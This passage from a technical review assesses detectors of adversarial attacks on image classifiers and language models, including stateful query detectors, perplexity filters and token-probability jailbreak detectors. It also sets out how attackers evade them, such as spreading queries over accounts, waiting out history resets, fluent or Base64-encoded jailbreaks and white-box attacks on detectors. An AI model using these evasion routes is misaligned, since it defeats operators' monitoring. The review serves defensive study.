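Another problem with windows defined by time is that the number of inputs varies, which changes the standard error. If a service receives 1,000 inputs in ten minutes by day and 100 by night, the standard error at night is 0.012. The daytime threshold, 0.0114 below normal, is then less than one standard error away, and about 17% of harmless night windows would cross it. Either the threshold has to depend on the number of inputs, or each window has to contain a fixed number of them, which delays the alarm at night.

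The baseline needs to be chosen as carefully as the window. Operators like to update it because legitimate traffic changes over months. But suppose a monitor compares each window of 1,000 inputs with the one before, and an attacker includes five more altered inputs in each window than in the last. Average confidence falls by less than 0.002 per window, far below any sensible threshold. After 40 windows, a fifth of the traffic is altered and average confidence has fallen from 0.92 to about 0.85, but no single comparison was likely to raise an alarm. With a fixed baseline, the drop in confidence would have passed the three-standard-error threshold in the seventh window.

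ADWIN, a method that Sethi and Kantardzic review, keeps a window of past traffic that grows while nothing changes. When two parts of the window have clearly different averages, ADWIN signals a change and drops the older part. A gradual attack can therefore become detectable as the difference between old and new traffic builds up. After ADWIN drops the older traffic, however, hostile traffic makes up much of the new baseline unless an engineer steps in.

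A fixed baseline avoids this but goes out of date, so any lasting change in honest traffic causes false alarms until the baseline is replaced. One compromise is to keep a fixed baseline alongside the moving one and replace the fixed one only after someone has inspected a sample of recent inputs. For efficiency, Rabanser and colleagues suggest sampling the inputs that a classifier most confidently distinguishes from the old data. If the deployed model answers those correctly, the change is probably harmless and the new traffic can enter the baseline.

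## Laboratory tests on sequences of related queries

An attacker searching for an adversarial example may send the model thousands of inputs, most of them slight variations on earlier ones. A window average mixes these inputs with everyone else's, and a score for a single input doesn't measure how it relates to the others. Stateful detection compares each query with earlier ones. Of the systems tested, one stateful detector comes closest to the combined alarm, because it alerts only if a signal from the inputs and a signal from the model's probabilities both indicate an attack.

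### The trail that a search leaves

Suppose an attacker has a photograph that the model labels "cat" and wants a nearly identical one that it labels "dog". Some attacks start from a picture of a dog and move it towards the cat photograph while the label stays "dog". They often use a binary search, which tries a blend of the two pictures, checks the label, and then tries a blend closer to one picture or the other. The model's probability for "cat" might be 0.05 for the dog picture and then 0.70, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.46 for successive blends.

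The later blends hardly differ from one another, their probabilities approach 0.5, and each blend depends on the answer to the previous one. An operator can look for any of these patterns. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) measured the similarity between queries on ImageNet and found that consecutive attack queries were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than two random photographs. Chen and colleagues explain that attackers can't easily avoid this because a single label reveals very little, so they have to try many points around the current picture to learn which direction leads towards the goal.

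Each of these inputs may look ordinary by itself. If near-copies of one typical photograph filled a whole window, average atypicality would fall, so the combined alarm would not go off no matter how low confidence dropped.

### Measuring the distance to earlier queries

Chen and colleagues' detector works in four steps:

1. Encode the query. A neural network turns each picture into 256 numbers, so that similar pictures get similar codes.
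2. Find the 50 nearest codes among the same account's earlier queries, and average their distances from the new one.
3. Flag the query if this average is below a threshold.
4. After a flag, clear the account's history. The operator can also close the account.

The encoder is needed because rotating a picture slightly changes many pixels but little of what a person sees. It learns from pairs of pictures. If $e_i$ and $e_p$ are the codes of a picture and a slightly altered copy, and $e_j$ and $e_n$ are the codes of two different pictures, training minimises

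$$\|e_i - e_p\|^2 + \max(0,\; m^2 - \|e_j - e_n\|^2)$$

The first term pulls the copies together, and the second pushes different pictures at least a distance $m$ apart. The researchers set $m^2$ to 10, so two different pictures with a squared distance of 4 add a penalty of 6, and a pair with a squared distance of 12 adds none.

This small example of the comparison uses three neighbours instead of 50. Suppose an account has sent pictures with codes (0.50, 0.50), (0.51, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.52), and now sends one at (0.51, 0.51). Its distances from the earlier pictures are 0.014, 0.010 and 0.014, which average 0.013. If an honest user's new picture is 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8 away from that user's three nearest earlier pictures, the average is 1.5. A threshold of 0.2 would separate the two averages.

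Chen and colleagues set the real threshold at the value where the detector would flag 0.1% of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, or 50 images, if they were all streamed through it as queries. The training images are mostly unrelated photographs, so the 0.1% rate does not apply to honest users who send many similar pictures.

The researchers tested two attacks that use only the labels a model returns. One uses many nearby samples to estimate which direction to move. It needed 325,200 queries on average and triggered 6,377 alarms from the detector. The other, the Boundary Attack, follows the border between two classes. It needed 14,720 queries on average and triggered 288 alarms.

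Those counts are close to the maximum possible. In *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2022) applied the same detector to attackers who repurpose someone else's model for their own task. They point out that a detector that needs $k$ earlier queries and clears its history after each alarm can raise at most one alarm per $k+1$ queries. With $k = 50$, the limits are about 6,376 and 289, so the detector raised an alarm almost every time it had collected enough history.

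Both attacks still succeeded every time, but an attacker who lost an account at each alarm would need hundreds or thousands of accounts to produce one adversarial example.

### Comparing queries from all accounts

Blacklight keeps one record for all accounts and rejects suspicious queries instead of closing accounts. Comparing every new picture with every old one would be too slow. Li, Shan and colleagues report that comparing one ImageNet picture with a million others took 23 minutes. Blacklight instead gives each picture a short fingerprint:

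1. Round the pixel values coarsely, so that very small changes usually disappear.
2. Write the values in one long row and slide a window along it, 20 values at a time. A small colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels gives 3,053 overlapping stretches.
3. Turn each stretch into a number with a secure hash function and a secret value. The same stretch always gives the same number, but nobody can work backwards from the number to the stretch.
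4. Keep the 50 highest numbers as the fingerprint.
5. Flag the query if it shares more than a set number of them, such as 25, with any earlier query.

When one pixel value changes enough to round differently, at most 20 of the 3,053 stretches change. On average, this replaces fewer than one of the fingerprint's 50 numbers, so near-copies have almost identical fingerprints.

Blacklight detected most of the attacks in its tests after two to six queries, and the Boundary Attack after fewer than 40 on average. It flagged over 90% of the queries in every other type of attack, while Chen and colleagues' detector flagged under 2%. This comparison favours Blacklight because the older detector can flag only one query in 51, or about 2%, however well it recognises similar pictures. The difference still matters to a service that rejects flagged queries. Li, Shan and colleagues found that, with rejection,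 persistent attackers never succeeded against Blacklight but succeeded 78% to 100% of the time against the older detector.

A match between two queries is weak evidence of an attack if honest users also send similar pictures. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore examines how a whole group of queries is connected. The detector links each new query to the most similar earlier one, if the two are similar enough. An attacker's search tends to produce a cluster of trial pictures around one point, then a step forward and another cluster. The detector adds up the similarities in each connected group and looks for unusually high totals. A neural network then checks whether the group's shape resembles that of an attack.

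The researchers tested six attacks on four image collections, with attack queries making up 1% of traffic. The table gives averages for their own detector, for Blacklight, and for PIHA, which fingerprints a blurred version of the picture. The last row comes from a separate test on 100 harmless videos of faces, with each frame sent as a query.

| | Blacklight | PIHA | Query provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
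| Attack queries flagged | 71% | 77% | 96% |
| Precision | 77% | 81% | 98% |
| Harmless queries flagged | 0.77% | 0.17% | 0.04% |
| Queries before detection | 5.1 | 5.0 | 20.2 |
| Harmless video frames flagged | 31.7% | 23.7% | 0.23% |

Examining the whole group delays detection by about 15 queries but removes most false alarms. Without the neural network that checks the group's shape, the average false-positive rate rose from zero to 5.3% in a test with one type of attack. However, the network was trained on the same types of attack it was tested on, so an unfamiliar attack might produce a shape that it fails to detect.

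The high precision also depended on how common attacks were. If only one query in 10,000 belonged to an attack, the same detection and false-positive rates would give a precision of about 19%.

The video test matters most for services that receive images from cameras. Blacklight flagged nearly a third of the harmless frames because consecutive frames can be as similar as consecutive attack queries. Similarity alone does not show whether the sender is attacking the model, so a second signal could help.

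### Counting answers near the boundary

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, describe an earlier method that flags an account if the model gives nearly equal probabilities to the top two classes for many of the account's queries. The method applies the margin-density idea from the tests on windows to each account instead of to all traffic.

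Counting queries by account can reveal a search that would be hard to detect in a window of queries from all accounts. Suppose 8% of normal queries fall near the boundary, and one account sends 20 queries that all do. In a window of 1,000 queries, these 20 raise the share near the boundary only from 8% to 9.8%, about two standard errors. If the account's 20 queries were normal, only one or two would be expected to fall near the boundary, so 20 would be extraordinary.

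If the attacker spreads the 20 queries over 20 accounts, each account sends only one and the signal disappears. The method would also flag an honest user who sends only blurred or ambiguous pictures. Lee, Fang and Chang add that the warning may come too late, because an attacker whose queries are near the boundary may already be close to success.

### Joining similarity to the model's probabilities

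Lee, Fang and Chang instead use the order in which the probabilities arrive. Their two-phase detector classifies a group of queries as an attack only if the group fails both phases.

The first phase groups similar queries. It takes random stretches of pixel values from each picture and counts how many match stretches from earlier queries. If enough match, the query joins a group. Once a group has at least 15 queries, it goes to the second phase. The required number of matches can be low (seven of 75 on ImageNet) because the second phase should remove harmless groups.

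The second phase takes the class that the model predicted for the group's first query and follows the probability of that class through the group. It then tests whether each value is related to the ones before it. The simplest measure of this is the correlation between neighbouring values:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (p_t - \bar p)(p_{t+1} - \bar p)}{\sum_t (p_t - \bar p)^2}$$

If five successive probabilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, then $r$ is 0.4. The same values in the order 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 give only 0.1. The detector uses the Ljung–Box test, which can also include correlations between values two or more steps apart. With neighbouring values only, its statistic for $n$ queries is

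$$Q = \frac{n(n+2)}{n-1}\, r^2$$

For 15 queries with a correlation of 0.6, $Q$ is 6.6, and the probability of getting a value at least that high by chance (the p-value) is about 1%. With a correlation of 0.2, $Q$ is 0.7 and the p-value is 39%. The detector reports an attack if the p-value is below 2.5%. Five queries are usually too few to reach that threshold. Even the steady fall from 0.9 to 0.5 gives a p-value of about 24%.

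Harmless video frames can pass the second check because, although frames from a fixed camera look alike, the next frame does not depend on the model's last answer. Noise and passing objects may move the probability up and down without any lasting pattern. In an attack, each query builds on earlier answers, so the probability tends to drift. The operator can run this test even if users see only labels, because the model still computes the probabilities.

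#### What the tests found

The researchers ran five attacks against models for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and a variant of HopSkipJump use only labels, while Square Attack and SimBA use probabilities. The researchers mixed the first 50 queries of an attack into a shuffled stream of 5,000 photographs and 2,000 stills from camera footage, keeping the attack queries in order. The table gives averages over the five attacks for Blacklight with its usual settings, Blacklight after a search for more accurate settings, and the new detector.

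| | Detection rate, CIFAR-10 | Detection rate, ImageNet | False-positive rate, CIFAR-10 | False-positive rate, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, usual settings | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Blacklight, tuned | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Two-phase detector | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

The best evidence that a second signal helps is the comparison with tuned Blacklight on CIFAR-10. Neither detector had measurable false positives, but the two-phase detector caught all the attack queries, while Blacklight caught only two thirds. A stricter similarity threshold could also remove false positives, but it would miss many attacks.

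However, some of the improvement may come from the new way of measuring similarity. The researchers did not report how either phase performed alone in this test, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of requiring both signals.

The average false-positive rate of 0.06 on ImageNet also needs care because the paper defines the term in two ways. For this test, it is the share of flagged queries that are harmless, or 1 minus precision. That would mean about three false flags for every 50 attack queries caught. Elsewhere the paper uses the ordinary definition, the share of harmless queries that are flagged. Under that definition, a rate of 0.06 would mean 60,000 false flags a day for a service with a million harmless daily queries. Of the attacks tested, the Boundary Attack had the highest false-positive rate, 0.09, and the lowest detection rate, 0.98.

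Shuffling the camera stills made the test easier for the second phase, since it would break up any gradual change in their probabilities. A second experiment used consecutive stills. The researchers made 100 sequences of 50 queries for each of four types and counted how many sequences each detector flagged. Each cell gives the CIFAR-10 count, then the ImageNet count.

| Type of sequence | Blacklight, usual settings | Blacklight, tuned | Two-phase detector |
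|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 100 / 100 | 53 / 41 | 100 / 100 |
| Unrelated photographs | 0 / 18 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| One photograph with random noise | 97 / 76 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Consecutive camera stills | 100 / 96 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The result for consecutive stills is encouraging because the two-phase detector still caught every attack and removed every false alarm. But a detector with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3% could plausibly produce none in 100 sequences. The second phase should also flag about 2.5% of sequences by chance, and it flagged 2% of harmless sequences when the researchers set its threshold. If all 200 noisy and camera sequences for each model had reached the second phase, it should have raised about five false alarms per model. There were none, and the paper does not explain why.

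Footage from other cameras could be harder to distinguish from an attack. As a street scene darkens at dusk, the model's probability for "car" may gradually fall. Successive values would then be correlated without any attacker, and the frames would also be similar enough to pass the first phase. A slow pan across a room could have the same effect. An operator would need to test such footage before relying on the second signal to remove false alarms.

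The detector also uses different signals from the combined alarm. Its input signal is closeness to recent queries rather than distance from normal data. Its probability signal is correlation over time, which can appear without a fall in average confidence. The experiments therefore support requiring an input signal and an output signal to agree, but the combined alarm's two signals may be the wrong ones for detecting query searches.

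### The trade-off in measuring similarity

Any detector that flags similar queries has to decide how similar is too similar. Hooda and colleagues calculated how this choice limits the detection rate. In their simplest case, reduced here to one number per picture, the detector rounds that number to the nearest integer and flags a query if an earlier one rounded to the same integer. Each harmless picture has its own integer, and false positives occur when a harmless picture strays into another's range. The attacker adds random noise with standard deviation $\beta$ to a picture. If $\alpha_{\text{fp}}$ is the false-positive rate, the detection rate cannot exceed

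$$1 - 2\,\big(1 - \Phi(0.5/\beta)\big)\,(1 - \alpha_{\text{fp}})$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the maximum detection rate is 95% if $\beta$ is 0.25, 68% if it is 0.5 and 38% if it is 1. Accepting more false alarms helps surprisingly little. At $\beta = 0.5$, raising the false-positive rate a hundredfold, to 10%, raises the maximum only from 68% to 71%.

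The general result covers detectors that compare distances between codes. Let $M$ be the average distance between two harmless inputs, $\delta$ the attacker's random change, and $K$ the ratio between the most and the least that the encoder stretches a distance. Then

$$\text{detection rate} \le P\!\left(\|\delta\| \le \frac{K M}{1 - \alpha_{\text{fp}}}\right)$$

This limit hardly matters for ordinary attacks. If attack queries are at least 20 times closer together than harmless photographs, as Li, Shan and colleagues measured, the right-hand side is close to 1. The limit becomes restrictive only if attack queries are nearly as far apart as harmless ones, or if many harmless inputs are similar to each other, as in video.

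Hooda and colleagues also tested the trade-off on random samples of up to a million images from each of two collections. When attack queries were spread more widely, both Blacklight and PIHA needed a higher false-positive rate to maintain the same detection rate. But the wider spacing gave the attacker a worse estimate of which direction to move, so the search made less progress. Attackers who adapt to stateful detectors have still defeated several of them, so results against standard attacks are a best case.

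### Attacks that leave too little history

A stateful detector misses zero-query attacks because the attacker searches for adversarial examples without querying the protected model. The combined alarm would miss them too. Chen and colleagues suggest combining their method with ensemble adversarial training, which trains the protected model on adversarial examples made with other models.

Attackers also benefit from preparing an attack on another model and finishing it with queries to the target. When Zheng and colleagues tested this approach, the attack needed fewer queries and succeeded more often. The detector became less effective, though the researchers still considered it a useful deterrent.

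Li, Zhang and colleagues found that, even without preparation, some attacks on small colour photographs finished within ten queries. Their detector examines only groups of more than 15 linked queries, and the two-phase detector needs at least 15, so neither can detect these attacks in time.

Spreading queries over many accounts defeats detectors that keep a separate history for each account, including boundary counting. A single record shared across accounts avoids this problem. Li, Zhang and colleagues mixed the first 200 queries from each of four attacks into traffic that was 99% harmless. Their detector flagged 94% to 97% of the attack queries, with a false-positive rate of 0.06% to 0.07%.

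A shared record of queries has to be cleared periodically. Blacklight's designers suggest doing this every day or two, and Li, Zhang and colleagues do it every 24 hours. An attacker could therefore stop before being detected and continue after the reset. Li, Zhang and colleagues calculate that such an attack would take 333 days on average, because it needs 6,721 queries and their detector catches it after about 20.

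Attacks varied widely around that average. The quickest combination in their tests needed only 167 queries on average, and the detector took about 45 to detect it, so four daily periods might be enough. Keeping the record longer would slow such an attacker, but it would require more storage and make each harmless picture more likely to match an earlier one by chance.

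## Tests on language models

A combined alarm for attacks on language models needs new versions of both signals, falling confidence and rising atypical inputs, because language models differ from image classifiers in their outputs and in the attacks they face. An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, while a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each step. Attacks on language models also have goals other than a wrong label. In a jailbreak, a user writes a prompt that makes the model break its rules, for example by giving instructions for a crime. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email.

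### Measuring how unusual a prompt is

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. For a prompt $x$ of $t$ tokens, Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, define it as

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \ln p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

where $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability of token $i$ given the tokens before it. If a prompt has three tokens with a probability of 0.1 each, its perplexity is 10, as if the model had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. If the last token has a probability of 0.0001 instead, perplexity rises to 100.

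Perplexity depends on wording and spelling, not on the writer's intent. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137 under GPT-2, a small language model. Changing "good" to "bad" raises it to 237, and misspelling "good" as "goodd" raises it to 1,045.

An unlikely token's effect on perplexity also depends on the length of the prompt. If the token with a probability of 0.0001 appears in a prompt with 29 others at 0.1, perplexity is only 12.6. A typo can therefore greatly raise the perplexity of a short message, while a strange passage in a long prompt can go undetected. One remedy is to measure perplexity token by token, as *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* does.

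The other common atypicality score is distance in embedding space. A network turns each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the monitor measures how far that embedding is from those of normal prompts, much as it would with image features.

### Why a low token probability is ambiguous

Confidence can be the probability of the answer's first token, an average over all its tokens, or the score of a separate classifier that labels prompts safe or unsafe. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) averages the log-probabilities of the prompt's tokens to measure how typical the prompt is, and those of the answer's tokens to measure confidence. These are simple versions of the combined alarm's two signals, but the paper uses them to look for hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up), not attacks.

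*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model completing the sentence "The Bank of Canada is expected to ___ interest rates". If "raise" has a probability of 0.6, "cut" 0.3 and "hold" 0.1, the entropy is 0.90, which reflects uncertainty about what will happen. But if the three words were "raise", "increase" and "lift", the entropy would still be 0.90, even though all three mean the same thing. Semantic entropy avoids this problem by sampling several answers and measuring how much their meanings differ, which takes more computation.

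Even when a model's uncertainty is real, the cause may not be an attack. *The First Token Knows* (2026) uses the entropy of the first meaningful answer token to detect hallucinations. A fall in average confidence could therefore mean only that users have started asking harder questions.

A model can also be confident in a harmful answer. Many automated jailbreaks search for a prompt that makes a chosen harmful reply as probable as possible, so a successful search may raise the model's confidence, as PGD does on images.

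### The perplexity tests of 2023

The first tests were on greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an attack that adds a string of tokens to a forbidden request and keeps changing them until the model is likely to begin its reply by agreeing. The string usually looks like gibberish, so it should be easy to detect by its perplexity.

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested a filter that flagged prompts whose perplexity exceeded the highest in a collection of harmful requests without any added string. On five models, the filter caught at least 99% of the GCG prompts. It also flagged an average of 6.3% of ordinary instructions, ranging from 2.7% on one model to 11% on another. A second version, which flagged a prompt if any stretch of ten tokens had high perplexity, caught all the GCG prompts but flagged 8.9% of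 the ordinary ones.

The researchers then let the attacker search for low perplexity as well. The new prompts almost always passed the plain filter, and 20% passed the version that checks ten-token stretches. However, meeting both aims was difficult, and the attack became about as ineffective as sending the harmful request without a suffix. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to ten helped the attacker, with 52% of these attacks working and 32% passing the stricter filter. Jain and colleagues concluded that rejecting one harmless prompt in ten would be unacceptable, but that a perplexity filter could still flag prompts for further checks.

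Alon and Kamfonas compared 1,407 GCG prompts with about 175,000 ordinary ones. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these ordinary prompts were very short, and others contained computer code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. The researchers therefore trained a classifier on perplexity and prompt length, which caught 355 of the 359 GCG prompts in the test set.

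The classifier also made far fewer false alarms than a plain perplexity threshold of 1,000. The published scores imply about one false alarm among some 26,000 ordinary test prompts for the classifier, compared with roughly 20 to 90 for the threshold. This is good evidence that a second signal can remove false alarms. Length worked because GCG prompts are long, whereas many harmless prompts with extreme perplexity are short. The result is little evidence that confidence would work as well, because confidence would have to separate the same two groups.

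The classifier caught none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test set. Their perplexity was similar to that of ordinary text, so no perplexity threshold could have separated the two well.

### Fluent attacks and unfamiliar prompts

Later attacks produce fluent text automatically. AutoDAN, for example, repeatedly combines and rewrites readable prompts and keeps those that work best. In the audit *Breaking the Assumptions* (August 2026), a perplexity detector raised no alarm at any of five thresholds on 3,000 records of fluent jailbreak attempts, 346 of which succeeded. The audit does not treat this as a design fault, since the detector was meant for a different type of attack.

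Distance in embedding space could still reveal a fluent prompt with an unusual structure. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, tested this with a small safety classifier based on GPT-2. Their system works as follows:

1. Train the classifier on 19,138 ordinary-language prompts, labelled safe or unsafe. An extra training objective uses 17,176 jailbreak prompts to teach it to separate familiar prompts from unfamiliar ones.
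2. Average the numbers that the second-to-last layer computes for a prompt's tokens. This gives the prompt's embedding.
3. Measure the Mahalanobis distance to the centre of the safe prompts and to the centre of the unsafe ones, and keep the smaller distance.
4. Flag the prompt as unfamiliar if that distance exceeds a threshold, such as the level that 99% of the training prompts fall below.
5. Use flagged prompts to update the classifier.

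The test set had 1,050 unfamiliar prompts, made by applying ten kinds of jailbreak to harmful requests. Some jailbreaks put the request into role-play or computer code, and others translated it into Zulu or encoded it. The 954 familiar prompts were in ordinary language, and 640 of them were also unsafe.

Yang and colleagues compared Mahalanobis distance with an energy score computed from the classifier's logits, a likelihood ratio between the model and a background model, and the variation among repeated predictions. Mahalanobis distance did best, with an F1 score of 96.1%. F1 combines precision and detection rate into a number that is high only if both are high. They report a precision of 96.8% and a detection rate of 95.5%, though their count of 992 detected prompts gives a detection rate of 94.5%.

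These figures imply that about 33 of the 954 familiar prompts (3.5%) set off false alarms, although the threshold should have flagged only 1% of the training prompts. If only one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, instead of more than half, the same error rates would give a precision of less than 3%.

Live traffic would also be harder because it includes unfamiliar prompts that are harmless, such as a question in Zulu or a pasted piece of code. All the unfamiliar prompts in the test were jailbreaks, so the test could not show whether the detector distinguishes harmless ones from attacks. Prompt length may also have helped the detector, because the researchers trained the classifier only on ordinary prompts of under 100 characters, and many jailbreak templates are longer.

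The updates raise a similar problem. The classifier needed a median of just two updates to reach its best performance against a new type of jailbreak, but the researchers updated it only with actual attacks. In deployment, harmless prompts flagged by mistake could also enter the training data.

Safety classifiers also have trouble with unfamiliar prompts. In a preliminary test, Yang and colleagues found that the widely used classifier LlamaGuard caught 72% of plain harmful requests but only 12% of the same requests encoded in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. A monitor that relied on such a classifier's score would have been least useful on the strangest inputs, and one that required both that score and a high distance would have missed most of them.

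### What the first tokens of an answer reveal

In *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested whether jailbreaks lower the probability of the first answer token. Their method, Free Jailbreak Detection (FJD), puts a short instruction such as "You are a good Assistant." before each prompt, which tends to raise the model's confidence more on ordinary prompts than on jailbreaks. FJD then divides the logits by a number called the temperature and flags the prompt if the resulting probability of the most likely first token is too low.

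Changing the temperature can change which of two answers has the higher confidence. At a temperature of 1, confidence is 0.73 for logits of 10, 9 and 1, and 0.79 for logits of 10, 8 and 8. At a temperature of 2, the first falls to 0.62 and the second to 0.58.

The table gives AUROCs for two models. "Cipher" prompts instruct the model to communicate in code. The hand-written prompts create a conflict between following instructions and following safety rules. The confidence column uses temperature scaling but no added instruction.

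| Attack | Model | High perplexity | Low first-token confidence | FJD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | Llama 2 7B | 0.817 | 0.887 | 0.958 |
| AutoDAN | Vicuna 13B | 0.789 | 0.047 | 0.937 |
| Cipher | Llama 2 7B | 0.007 | 0.964 | 0.990 |
| Cipher | Vicuna 13B | 0.026 | 0.303 | 0.888 |
| Hand-written | Llama 2 7B | 0.533 | 0.924 | 0.964 |
| Hand-written | Vicuna 13B | 0.529 | 0.551 | 0.949 |

Low confidence is a useful sign of attack on Llama 2, but AutoDAN makes Vicuna far more confident than ordinary prompts do. Perplexity doesn't detect the cipher prompts because their fixed format makes them more predictable than normal text. With a 1% false-positive rate for each signal, an alarm that combined the two and scored prompts individually could catch at most 4.8% of the AutoDAN prompts on Vicuna 13B and 0.7% of the cipher prompts on Llama 2 7B.

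FJD avoids much of this by changing how it measures confidence, and it adds almost no computing time. But an attacker who knew both the model and the detector reduced FJD's AUROC on Vicuna 7B to 0.48, no better than guessing. The AUROC stayed near 0.90 against similar attacks prepared on other models. The operator has to choose the temperature using training examples, and Chen, Xia and colleagues caution that the method works better on some models than others.

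The detector in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (Candogan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) takes the 50 highest token probabilities at each of the first five positions of the answer and gives their negative logarithms to a classifier trained on normal and attacked prompts. The classifier can therefore learn any difference in these probabilities, not just a fall in confidence.

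On Llama 2, the detector caught 99.75% of GCG prompts and all AutoDAN prompts, with false-positive rates of 0.25% or less. It was less accurate on other models. On GPT-4, where OpenAI's interface provided only the five highest probabilities per position, it caught 85% of attacks and flagged 9.5% of harmless prompts, but that test included only 40 attacks. The training and test sets contained the same types of attack, so these rates may overstate how well the detector works on new types.

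### What requiring both signals would have caught

Candogan and colleagues also ran a perplexity filter on the same test prompts. They did not combine it with their detector, but the published rates put bounds on how well a combined rule could have performed. The table shows the share of prompts flagged on Vicuna, with a range where the rates do not determine how many prompts both detectors flagged. PAIR and PAP are two more attacks that produce readable prompts, and the last two rows cover harmless prompts.

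| Prompts | Perplexity filter | Token-probability detector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 75.3% | 99.0% | 74.3–75.3% |
| AutoDAN | 0% | 95.8% | 0% |
| PAIR | 100% | 79.3% | 79.3% |
| PAP | 0% | 84.0% | 0% |
| Ordinary instructions | 0.25% | 12.5% | 0–0.25% |
| Questions about a sentence | 2.65% | 11.65% | 0–2.65% |

Requiring both detectors to flag a prompt would have cut the token-probability detector's false alarms by more than three quarters, but it would have missed every AutoDAN and PAP prompt. It would be better than using the perplexity filter alone only if it removed many of that filter's false alarms, and the published rates do not show whether it would.

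AutoDAN's 0% detection rate is consistent with its perplexity AUROCs of about 0.8 in the FJD tests, because a strict threshold can miss prompts that have higher perplexity than most ordinary ones.

Two other designs use different signals. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) uses the network's middle layers to track how the entropy of next-token predictions changes as the model reads the prompt. *SelfGrader* (2026) computes a jailbreak score from a model's logits for tokens that form an ordered scale. Either signal could replace answer confidence in a combined alarm, although neither measures the same thing.

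### Prompt injection and live traffic

Published tests of output-token confidence against prompt injection are hard to find, and the closest evidence is discouraging for both signals. *"Someone Hid It"* (2026) attacked search systems built on language models, using altered documents whose perplexity stayed within the collection's normal range. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) found that misleading context led a model to give wrong answers with higher logits than usual. If hidden instructions have the same effects, a poisoned document would look normal and the model would follow its instructions with high confidence.

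None of these studies tests the combined alarm on live traffic, and nearly all score prompts individually. Averaging over a window would dilute attacks here too, and a jailbreaker may need only one prompt that works. Jain and colleagues' filter flagged 6.3% of ordinary prompts. At that rate, it would take about 25 GCG prompts in a window of 1,000 to raise the number flagged by three standard deviations, even if the filter caught all of them.

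Harmless changes in traffic could easily cause larger shifts than an attack. If a service opened in a country whose language was rare in the model's training data, perplexity would probably rise and confidence might fall in the same window. An operator could reduce these false alarms by keeping a separate baseline for each language, if each language had enough traffic to fill its own windows.

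## What deployed systems show about false alarms and real attacks

Operators of deployed models can find plenty of advice and software for monitoring confidence and unusual inputs, but far less evidence about how often the resulting alarms are correct.

### What guidance, law and products ask for

The recommendation closest to the combined alarm is in the *AI Incident Response Framework* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group that writes security guidance. The framework lists twelve things to log when a model is in use, including the model's confidence and a measure of drift, meaning a change in inputs or outputs over time. According to CoSAI, a very low confidence score may come from an uncertain model or from an attacker, and an unusually high score on a manipulated input may be a sign of evasion. The combined alarm covers only the first case, because a rise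 in confidence can never set it off. The framework also lists confidence and drift separately and does not make an alert depend on both.

In an article on responding to AI incidents, Microsoft names four signals that traditional security monitoring does not cover: anomalous output patterns, spikes in user reports, unexpected behavior after an update, and shifts in the confidence of classifiers that check for harmful content. It adds that many organisations do not yet record these signals. OWASP advises operators to correlate signals from different controls and warns that no single source is sufficient for AI agents. Correlating signals could mean requiring two of them to agree or adding up weak evidence from several.

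An entry in PromptRiskDB's *Technical* category of defences recommends the either-signal approach, blocking any input that is adversarial or atypical, resembles previous attacks, or comes from a suspicious internet address.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) is a regularly updated catalogue of attacks on AI systems from a US non-profit research organisation. It labels each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realized, where "realized" means that attackers have used it in a real incident. These labels help an operator decide which attacks to prepare for, but they do not measure how well any alarm detects them. MITRE also notes that attackers can prepare some attacks offline, which makes that stage hard to counter. NIST (2026) has announced a mathematical proof that it says supports continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems, but this does not establish which signals to monitor.

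European law is similarly general. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, their security measures must prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including adversarial examples. The article does not specify detection signals or a maximum false-positive rate. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

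*Detect adversarial inputs using Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor and Amazon SageMaker Debugger*, an AWS tutorial, shows how to build an hourly monitor for an image classifier. The monitor uses the MMD test to compare the features of recent inputs with those of normal images. AWS ran the test 100 times for each of several layers of the network, on sets of 100 normal and 100 attacked images. The test detected the attack 3% of the time in the first layer, 84% in the eighth and 100% in the fourteenth and fifteenth.

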